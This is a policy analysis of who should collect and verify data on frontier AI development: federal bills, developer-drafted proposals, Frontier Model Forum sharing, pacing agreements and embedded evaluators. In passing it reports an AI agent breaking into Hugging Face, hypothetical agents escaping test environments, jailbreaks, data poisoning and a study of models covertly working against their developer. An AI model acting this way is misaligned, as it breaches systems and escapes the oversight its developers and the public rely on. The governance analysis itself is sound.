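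A compulsory reporting law can also define reportable incidents poorly. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, with penalties of up to $2 million a day. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. As drafted, the bill would probably not have required OpenAI to report the breach that prompted it, because the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing.

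The next argument is that a report is of little use if nobody can punish a false one. Under ARI's blueprint, developers would face penalties for knowingly false statements and for failing to keep the required records, but not for honest errors they corrected. A framework from Representative Pramila Jayapal goes further, requiring executives to sign quarterly safety certifications under penalty of perjury, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). A trade association can expel a member that lies, and an independent institute can sue if it has a contract, but neither can prosecute anyone. However, the state can punish lies in reports that go to someone else. American securities law forbids company officers to mislead their auditors, who work for private firms, and an AI law could protect an independent verifier in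 the same way.

ARI also promises that no developer would face a penalty for a truthful disclosure alone. But what officials learn from a filing could still lead to heavier reporting duties or count against the developer's compliance with its own safety framework. A company that expects a frank report to bring examiners to its offices has some reason to word it cautiously, whoever holds the data.

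Government's claim to the data is strongest when someone has to act on an accurate report. ARI proposes letting senior federal officials immediately halt the development, internal use or release of a dangerous model. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of severe harm that was present or imminent. Officials could hardly gather that evidence in three days if they had never seen the developer's data.

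Officials might not need to hold all the data. An independent holder could keep the routine filings and pass on only the alarming ones. But the holder would then decide what counted as alarming, and officials would have no way of noticing a danger it had missed. This risk is smaller when an independent expert can recognise the danger, as with a model that gives working instructions for a biological weapon. Experts would find it harder to say in advance which quarterly rise in research automation should worry the government, so officials have a better case for seeing those figures themselves.

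Supporters also want a single recipient because it could see patterns across companies. If five developers each had one near miss in which an agent slipped out of a test environment, each might blame a fault in its own software, while someone with all five reports would suspect a common weakness. An independent institute could spot this as easily as a ministry. The government's advantage is that it can combine the reports with intelligence about foreign attackers and with its own classified tests. It loses part of that advantage if the reports go to separate agencies. Kolt and colleagues think that arrangement may suit cyber and biological risks better, and ARI also allows it.

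### The bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three substantial bills on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up a system of evaluations and give the government power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ in who would test the models, and so in who would hold the most detailed results.

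The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. The sponsors also plan compulsory safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Evaluators inside a company depend less on what it chooses to write down, but because they work for the government, it becomes harder to distinguish the company's data from the government's.

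The draft, which Hashim and colleagues quote, would also let CAISI require developers to specify and respect "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to frontier model development. CAISI could require them to maintain a specified level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

Limits of this kind would need more exact data than any rule now in force requires. Suppose a developer may at most double its training compute each year, and its last model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The limit for the next one is 6 × 10^26. The developer uses 5 × 10^26 on the main run and 2 × 10^26 on fine-tuning and synthetic data. It has complied if only the main run counts, but has exceeded the limit by a sixth if everything counts. At present a developer gains little by choosing a narrow definition of training compute, but under a limit the choice could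 decide whether it may build the model. CAISI would have to set the definition before it set the limit, and it would need some way to check the figures developers report.

The draft's weak point is timing. The commerce secretary would get emergency powers to halt models almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would be about 11 times larger by then.

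Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The Act would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Under a reporting law, officials must discover that a company has withheld data before they can penalise it. Under a licensing law, they can refuse to approve an incomplete application, so the company loses if data are missing. But requiring approval before release does not by itself cover a model that a developer keeps for its own research.

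Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three bills and contains no binding federal safety standards. The original, which Republican Jay Obernolte sponsored in July, would have required model cards (public summaries of how a model works and performs), risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that varied by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would also have stopped states from adding new duties in several of these areas. Broadband Breakfast reports that Trahan's version would keep state laws that offer stronger protections. Obernolte has not formally joined her revision.

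The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills both rely on independent verification organisations to test models, while the government keeps the power to block a model. Their sponsors evidently do not think an agency has to run the tests to act on the results. Both bills support compulsion and government authority, but they would leave more of the detailed data in private hands than SAFE would.

An earlier bill, proposed in 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The weights are the model's learned parameters, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. Officials do not need the weights to know how much compute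 a developer used or how many customers it has. Testing may require access to the model, but the government can arrange that without keeping a copy of the weights.

Leading senators have discussed lighter duties. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that in September Republican leader John Thune was working with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar on a measure that would let the commerce secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions and send in government auditors. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes a plan from Senator Maria Cantwell under which developers would disclose material safety and security risks, report serious incidents and give testers the access they need. Both would give officials information about particular dangers, but not the regular series of figures needed for forecasting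 or limiting growth.

Any bill that has not passed by early January lapses when the present Congress ends. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the incoming Democratic majorities at 259 or more seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Reuters reported in September that President Trump had suggested he would not sign new rules for AI. If every member voted, Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto. So a compulsory federal system probably needs either Trump's consent or many more Republican supporters than SAFE has now.

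### The developers' own proposals

Developers have also proposed federal laws. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that under the bill developers would test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and reports on new models, and report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators registered with the department would review each company regularly, and would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finding an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill.

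Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend a model. The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

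OpenAI's federal framework would likewise rely on private assessors, who would have to build their field from nothing. The Institute for Security and Technology says in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that the framework's requirements would have real force only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. It adds that government assessors might be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier developers. ARI would also start with government examiners, but expects there will eventually be more work than they can handle.

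The table compares who would do the testing and what the government could do with the results.

| Proposal | Main testers | Government's power over models |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Block release, order emergency halts, require limits on growth |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Refuse approval for release |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Block dangerous models |
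| ARI's blueprint | Government at first, with accredited verifiers possible later | Emergency orders, subject to court review |
| Anthropic's October draft | Registered evaluators, whom developers may pay | Ask a judge to halt a model |
| OpenAI's framework | Private assessors | A check that depends on CAISI's capacity |

Critics object that regulated companies are writing the definitions that will determine what they must report and when anyone may stop them. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that Anthropic's draft bill put business interests ahead of safety and might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Recent events support the second claim. Export-control restrictions forced Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models from 12 June until 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft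 AI bill would let Washington block?*. Four months later, the company proposed a law under which the government could usually force a similar suspension only with a judge's approval and when a catastrophe was imminent.

Anthropic's draft uses thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion to limit when the government may intervene. California's SB 53 uses similar thresholds, but to define the risks that developers must assess and report, so the resemblance doesn't make them an established standard for intervention. A high threshold is much more dangerous when it limits intervention, because officials who wait until a catastrophe is imminent may have little time left to prevent it.

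Max von Thun of Open Markets Institute Europe, which campaigns against monopolies, makes a broader version of the charge in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. He believes that many people in the industry are sincere about safety, but points out that the leading American companies also face cheaper rivals, many of them Chinese developers whose models anyone can download. Rules that burdened those rivals would suit the American companies. This objection applies somewhat less to Anthropic's proposal, which would cover only developers whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. Most small competitors would be exempt, and Anthropic itself would bear much of the cost.

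An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the bill would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments" and would require independent evaluation, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier developers had done, though weaker than the original FRONTIER Act. ARI defends consulting the companies more generally, because they have the deepest technical knowledge. ARI would let the companies contribute to standards and leave the decision to the regulator.

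Within days of the leak, Anthropic promised to revise its draft bill, as Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline with evaluators inside companies, mandatory risk assessments before training or internal use, and government authority to block unsafe models. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that the outline was more detailed than proposals from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI, but that some safety experts still thought it would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. Anthropic changed its position after outsiders had read the draft, which is a reason to make such drafts public and only weak evidence that companies would write adequate rules in private.

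The change between October and November is larger for data collection than the argument about motives suggests. Under the October draft, as Baker Botts summarises it, Commerce would receive incident reports and evaluators' warnings, but no routine figures on compute, customers or research automation. Amodei's outline includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a powerful new model to build its successor. Whoever enforced that wait would need to know when the model was ready, when the developer's staff began to use it and what they used it for, information that only the developer has at present.

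## The case for sharing among developers or through a trade association

Developers can share data with each other without an act of Congress, and six of them have had an agreement to do so since March 2025. One advantage of such exchanges is speed. Suppose a developer discovers a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards, and it gets the model to help with a dangerous pathogen. Other developers build their safeguards in similar ways, so the same wording may work on their models. If the developer shared it with them, their engineers could test it and start on a fix the same day. If the developer told only the government, an official would first have to understand the jailbreak, work out which other companies were exposed and get clearance to warn them. State laws give developers days to report incidents, and might not require them to report a jailbreak that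 nobody had yet misused.

Developers may also tell each other things they would not tell a regulator. A developer that tells an agency about a near miss risks an inspection, but if it tells a rival, it may hear about the rival's near misses in return. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's trade association, makes this argument in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), warning that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear penalties, lawsuits or competitive harm. But rivals can use what they learn to compete, so developers will probably be more open about attacks and accidents than about anything that affects sales.

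Developers also need to know what their rivals are doing if they want to slow down together. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one became necessary. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone does better if all hold back, but each does better still by racing while the others wait.

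An invented example shows how shared data could help developers keep an agreement. Every month, two developers get 3 points each if both go slowly and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. They agree to go slowly for a year. A developer that cheats from the first day gains 1 point for every month its rival fails to notice, then loses 2 for every month after that, because the rival starts racing too. If the rival notices after one month, the cheater gains 1 point and loses 22. If the rival takes nine months, the cheater gains 9 and loses only 6. The break-even point is eight months, so slow or patchy data could ruin an agreement that both sides wanted. Even fast data would not stop a developer from cheating in the last month, because its rival would have no later month in which to respond.

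### How the Frontier Model Forum works

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. xAI is the most prominent developer that has not joined. The founders said they would set the Forum's charter and funding themselves and lead it through a working group and an executive board. Its executive director told a House subcommittee that it is an industry-supported non-profit with a policy against lobbying (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). The Forum is registered under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, the category for business leagues, which, unlike charities, exist to advance their members' common interests.

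In the same testimony, Meserole said he would refrain from advocating specific policies. But he recommended that policymakers strengthen existing information channels, naming the Forum's among them, instead of creating entirely new ones. That may be good advice, since existing channels can be used sooner than new ones. But Meserole heads the Forum, so he could be expected to favor existing channels.

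All six members are party to the voluntary agreement of March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page lists what it covers:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in a model's training data
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or tamper with it, including who might be behind them and how they operate
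- capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in weapons development, cyberattack or acting autonomously

The agreement also limits how recipients may use the information. The May 2026 brief lists nine permitted uses, all restricted to safety and security, including threat detection, model evaluations, safeguards and safety research. Under this fairly strict limit, a company that learned about a weakness in a rival's model could use the information to fix its own model but not to win over the rival's customers. The limit would be harder to enforce than to write, because an engineer who has read about a rival's unreleased capabilities cannot forget them when planning the next product.

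The Forum's published descriptions of the agreement do not mention training compute, chip counts, customer numbers, release dates or the share of research that AI systems carry out. The closest item is autonomy, which is listed under capabilities of concern. A member could warn the others that its new model can run experiments unaided, but that would not tell them how much of the company's research the model does. Members therefore do not appear to exchange compute or usage figures under this agreement. The exchange is confidential, so outsiders cannot be certain, but the Forum describes its scope as deliberately narrow and says it designed the system to comply with antitrust law.

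*FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a February 2026 update from the Frontier Model Forum, reports that members have shared vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum has also used the exchange to develop guidance and test sets for prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. Its May brief attributes concrete improvements in safety and security at member firms to the first year of sharing. Neither document gives the number of reports, the time they took to reach other members or an example of a flaw fixed as a result. The claimed improvements are plausible because such sharing is routine in cybersecurity, but the only evidence for them is the Forum's own account.

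Timing is another weakness. Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, reviewed the voluntary commitments developers had signed and found that none required developers to share information on dangerous capabilities before releasing a model. They want developers to disclose early signs of such capabilities as soon as internal tests reveal them. The 2025 agreement covers this kind of information, but its published terms set no deadline for sharing it. Pistillo and Stix also propose a different recipient, government AI safety institutes, which could protect the information by classifying it and pass it to their counterparts abroad.

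### Sharing about model copying

In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to detect Chinese competitors copying their models, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). This kind of copying is called distillation, in which a developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions and trains a cheaper model on the answers. Many companies legitimately distill their own models, but the three companies' terms of service forbid outsiders to distill theirs.

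Suppose someone copying AI models opens 9,000 accounts, split evenly among the three companies. Each company sees 3,000 accounts that behave a little oddly. If the companies compare notes and find the same payment details and odd questions at all three, they can close all 9,000 accounts.

Meserole gives a safety reason for stopping this: the copy acquires the original's capabilities without its safeguards. There is an equally good commercial reason, since many of the Chinese models in question are cheaper or free to run, as *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) notes. It was published by FDD, a Washington think tank focused on national security. The members were therefore sharing information to protect both the public and their own revenue, and nobody outside can tell which mattered more in a given case.

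This kind of sharing also brings members closer to the data that the agreement excludes. FDD warns that it may involve large quantities of user data or other information that companies use to set prices, which is one reason companies have been cautious. A list of suspicious accounts, for example, shows how some customers use a rival's product. Sharing can also hurt innocent customers. If one company mistakenly flags a start-up that tests models with unusually heavy traffic, the start-up might lose access to all three companies' models at once.

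### Sharing and reporting as separate systems

In its May 2026 brief, the Forum distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Sharing is continuous, usually voluntary and runs in several directions. Reporting usually runs one way, from a company to an authority, after an event that meets a legal definition. The Forum argues that near misses and other minor events should generally be handled through sharing, and that companies will share less if taking part triggers a duty to report.

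This distinction is sensible, and a law could respect it by stating that a message to a peer does not itself create a reporting duty. But the Forum also recommends narrow definitions of incidents, written with input from the companies that would have to report them, and deadlines that leave time for thorough analysis. Although each recommendation has a reasonable justification, together they would give officials fewer and later reports, while the members had more complete information. The early warnings that would go only to peers would cover the events a government would most want to hear about before deciding whether a catastrophe is near.

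### Amodei's proposal for coordination

A slowdown would require sharing far more than threat reports. On 4 September 2026, the lawmakers who led the drafting of three state laws on frontier AI published a letter calling on developers to work together to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026). Eight days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), published a plan for doing so in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He believes AI's growing ability to build its successors has made progress drastically faster since about the summer. He also fears that a more capable version of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months.

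Under Amodei's plan, developers would first give outside evaluators access like that of employees. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", though the plan does not call for a halt to training. Democratic governments would also try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination among rival developers raise legal problems and would need government support.

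*AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists three things that Amodei suggested developers could limit: the compute used in training, the nature of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. It also describes how a capability checkpoint might work. For instance, a model that could exploit software flaws at a certain success rate would have to pass specified alignment tests before its developer continued. The table shows what information each limit would require and how a rival could use it.

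| Limit | Data needed to check it | What a rival could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Total compute under a common definition, and chips available | Budget and spare capacity |
| Training runs | Start date, length and type of training | When the next model will be ready |
| AI improving AI | Date a model enters internal use, and its share of research compute | How fast the company's research is moving |
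| Capability checkpoint | Test scores before release, with test conditions | Strengths and weaknesses of an unreleased product |

These are mostly the figures that the Forum's agreement leaves out. Someone other than a rival could check them. The paper *Coordinated Pausing* sets out four ways for developers to stop when tests reveal a dangerous capability. In one, a single auditor tests every participant's models, and all the participants pause if any model fails. Each developer would then need to know only the result. Amodei likewise relies on embedded evaluators to make any commitments verifiable.

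The participants would still need some shared data before they could set a limit. If every developer plans to use 3 × 10^26 FLOP on its next model, a limit of 5 × 10^26 restrains nobody. Someone has to collect the plans to choose a limit that would restrain developers. If the developers negotiate the limit among themselves, each will learn something about the others from the numbers they are willing to accept.

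In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, Amodei calls regulation of all US frontier developers the most effective way to control the pace of AI development, because it also covers those unwilling to cooperate. He also supports voluntary coordination because laws take time. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that companies should set standards together in parallel with regulation.

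Some steps need no coordination. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company did not have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). In November, Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one. Parekh's *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026) reports that it also delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law. The difference may indicate how much a developer will give up when it cannot be sure that its rivals are doing the same. By then Amodei was also describing his second step differently. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) summarises it as democratic governments and industry working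 together, and most of his new proposals were for legislation.

### The nuclear industry's example

The nearest precedent for an industry-run body with real influence is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American nuclear operators founded it in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, and every company that runs a commercial nuclear plant there belongs to it. Plants send INPO reports of equipment failures, operating errors and near misses, and INPO analyses them and circulates the lessons. Plants also supply standard performance figures, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns and workers' radiation doses. Roughly every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies visits each plant, watches people at work and grades the plant.

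INPO cannot fine an operator or withdraw its licence, so it relies on embarrassment and money. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a study of the institute, the political scientist Joseph Rees describes how chief executives learned the grades in front of their peers at an annual meeting. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums. Competent operators cared about weak ones because another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public against every plant, which is why Rees calls them hostages of each other. Amodei appeals to a similar interest when he asks every frontier developer to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

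Peer pressure failed at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where INPO criticised the management for years without getting adequate changes. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a scathing assessment of its management, and top executives left soon afterwards. INPO's criticism had more force once the company needed the NRC's permission to reopen the plant. Unplanned shutdowns across the industry fell steeply over the following years, but the NRC was tightening its supervision at the same time, so INPO does not deserve all the credit.

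Frontier AI lacks several of the conditions that helped INPO. No American regulator licenses frontier models, so a developer that ignores its peers can keep operating. Every operator belongs to INPO, while the Forum has six member companies. The operators also had less to fear from one another. In 1979 most American utilities were regional monopolies that sold power at regulated prices, so a utility that admitted to a faulty valve did not lose customers to a neighbour. OpenAI and Anthropic sell to the same customers and could lose them to each other within weeks.

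INPO's reports are also confidential. A public-interest group sued to obtain copies that INPO had given the NRC, and in 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the agency to keep them secret. The public could accept this more easily because the NRC had its own inspectors at the plants and published their findings, so people didn't have to rely on the industry's assurances that its reactors were safe.

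### The conflict of interest

A trade association's members decide what it counts. The Forum's members chose to share information about attacks and dangerous capabilities, but not the figures anyone would need to limit the members' growth. If they agreed to count compute, they would also write the definition, and each would favour one that made its own total look small. Outsiders could not easily object, because they would see neither the figures nor the discussion behind the definition.

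Companies outside the Forum may miss warnings that members receive, leaving their users more exposed to known attacks. They would also have no vote on standards that customers, insurers or regulators might later treat as normal for the whole industry. The Forum said in February that it intended to try sharing with frontier developers that are not members. That would help xAI more than it would help a small company trying to reach the frontier.

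Critics from different political camps, who agree on little else about regulation, focus on the commercial advantage to AI companies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine but notes that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Hanley and Rao, in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". *The American Conservative* predicts a cartel that would protect established companies from newcomers.

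A post on X, which the newsletter The Code archived without showing its author, responds in Anthropic's defence that the company tries to design rules that slow the leaders and favour smaller competitors. It claims that California's SB 53 completely exempts companies below $500 million in revenue, but only the law's heavier duties depend on revenue. The post adds that Anthropic's preferred form of pacing would restrain the very best models but not developers that are catching up.

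The conflict of interest is mild for threat reports. A member gains little from hiding a jailbreak that also works on its rivals' models, and it would want the same warning from them. Members may still keep quiet about failures that embarrass them, so the exchange cannot replace a legal duty to report serious incidents. Admitting more companies would remove much of the unfairness to outsiders, and the Forum could publish the number of reports and the usual time to a fix without helping an attacker. With those changes, developers could reasonably hold this kind of data.

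For capacity data, however, the members' reply depends on how the limit is written. Suppose the leader's last model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP and a challenger's took 1 × 10^26. If each may at most double its compute every year, then after two years the leader can use 2 × 10^27 and the challenger 4 × 10^26. The leader is still five times ahead, and the agreement has protected its position. If both instead face a ceiling of 1 × 10^27, the challenger can catch up. Anthropic's stated preference is closer to the ceiling, but in a private negotiation the leaders would have strong reason to prefer the doubling rule, and the figures to work out which rule suited them. A trade association is therefore a poor choice to hold data on compute plans, internal use and release dates, even if all its members are sincere about safety.

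## The case for an independent holder or verifier

A body that neither builds AI models nor regulates them could hold the data that rivals should not see and that developers hesitate to give a government. It has no products whose release it could time around a competitor's plans, and it cannot fine a developer for what it reports. Its supporters want it to see the raw records, check them and pass on only what each recipient needs. For the imaginary run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the regulator might get confirmation that the total exceeded 10^26, the public might get an industry average, and rivals would get nothing about the run itself.

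An independent body can estimate figures from outside, verify them from inside a developer, or run a database to which several developers contribute. Estimating requires no permission, but verifying requires the developer's consent or a law that makes consent unnecessary. A shared database covers only the developers that contribute to it. Epoch AI produces outside estimates for frontier AI, and METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, does much of the verification. Nobody appears to run a shared database of compute and usage, though aviation has long had comparable databases.

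### Estimating from outside

Epoch AI, founded in 2022, is funded mainly by grants and also does commissioned work for developers. Because it works largely from public evidence, it holds little confidential data that could leak, and a developer cannot stop an unwelcome estimate by withdrawing access. The drawback is that its published summaries give no training compute figure for the leading models of 2026. Its chip counts are still useful as a check. If a developer reported using only a small fraction of the compute its known data centres could supply, an official would know to question that company first.

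### Verifying from inside

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) began in 2022 as a team at another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. It is now the main supplier of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to having them in September 2026, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants the public to be able to hold it accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as compute and training information, is commercially sensitive. The same reasoning would apply to independent holders in general. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that outside testers usually saw only the finished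 model shortly before release, while the attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development.

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes terms that give six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture. If architecture includes the number of parameters, METR would have to calculate training compute from chip-hours rather than from parameters and tokens. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings on risk, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

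Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators station inside large banks. As Holland & Knight note, this arrangement requires no coordination among competitors, so it avoids the antitrust problem that pacing agreements raise. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the comparison works against Anthropic, because big banks get whole teams of resident examiners and six people cannot audit a frontier lab. His objection is stronger for some data than for others. Six people could check the compute of a few large training runs a year, but they could not review everything that thousands of AI agents do inside the company.

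METR had already begun a separate study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR spent 11 weeks on internal data and staff interviews, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. It estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

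Those scores came from Anthropic's own version of an Epoch AI index, and the company refused a few of METR's requests for data. METR was therefore interpreting the developer's records more than auditing them. METR acknowledged in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that its practices would not work against a developer that tried to game the review.

Even so, access let METR catch a discrepancy that no outsider could have noticed from Anthropic's public risk report. The August report put the speed-up that AI gave the company's research at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version gave a central estimate just under two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

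Outsiders could not check METR's work either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he replied that the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. The risk of helping other developers is a good reason to keep the methods secret. It is a less convincing reason to withhold a growth rate alone, which shows rivals that a speed-up is possible but not how to achieve it.

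OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but finds that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Each organisation has a defined project. Apollo's team of six, for example, has four months to find out whether models could covertly work against their developer. Apollo may publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The initial assessments concern alignment and safeguards, so they would not produce regular figures on compute or customers.

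### Checking a compute figure

Checkers compare a developer's figure with records that someone else keeps. For the imaginary run, the cloud provider should have billed 216 million chip-hours, and the chip seller should have shipped at least 100,000 chips to the site. If each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, the site needs 140 megawatts, and its electricity meter should record about 300,000 megawatt-hours over 90 days. A developer that declared only 30,000 chips would have trouble explaining that reading, because 30,000 chips would draw only 42 megawatts.

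These records show how much work the site could have done, but not what the work was. Suppose the developer reports that half the chips did the final training run, using 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, while the other half ran experiments. The bill, chip count and meter reading would be the same if the whole site had trained one model. A checker would need the job logs to distinguish the two cases, and only the developer has them.

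Since a developer could alter its logs, a verifier might also repeat part of the training. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes how this could work. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals, along with the data used between them. The verifier picks a few intervals at random, repeats the training and checks whether it leads from one saved copy to the next. Repeating 1% of the imaginary run would cost about $4 million at the rental price assumed earlier, which a frontier developer could afford but most nonprofits could not.

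| Evidence | What it can confirm | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider's bill | Chip-hours rented | What the chips did; work on the developer's own machines |
| Chip count | Maximum capacity | How busy the chips were |
| Electricity meter | Roughly how hard the site worked | Whether it was training models or serving customers |
| Job logs | Chips assigned to each run | Altered entries; work done elsewhere |
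| Repeating part of the training | That the declared run produced the declared model | Other runs that the developer did not declare |

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief, surveys equipment that would reduce the need to trust the developer. Tamper-detecting power meters and monitors on the links between chips could report their readings remotely. The link monitors might help identify training, because chips that train one model together exchange data almost constantly. Neither device could show what the chips were computing. New chips could eventually record that themselves, but expert estimates ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to never. The board finds such hardware most attractive where no inspector is acceptable to everyone, as between rival states. An American developer that lets a verifier read its logs can do without it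 for now.

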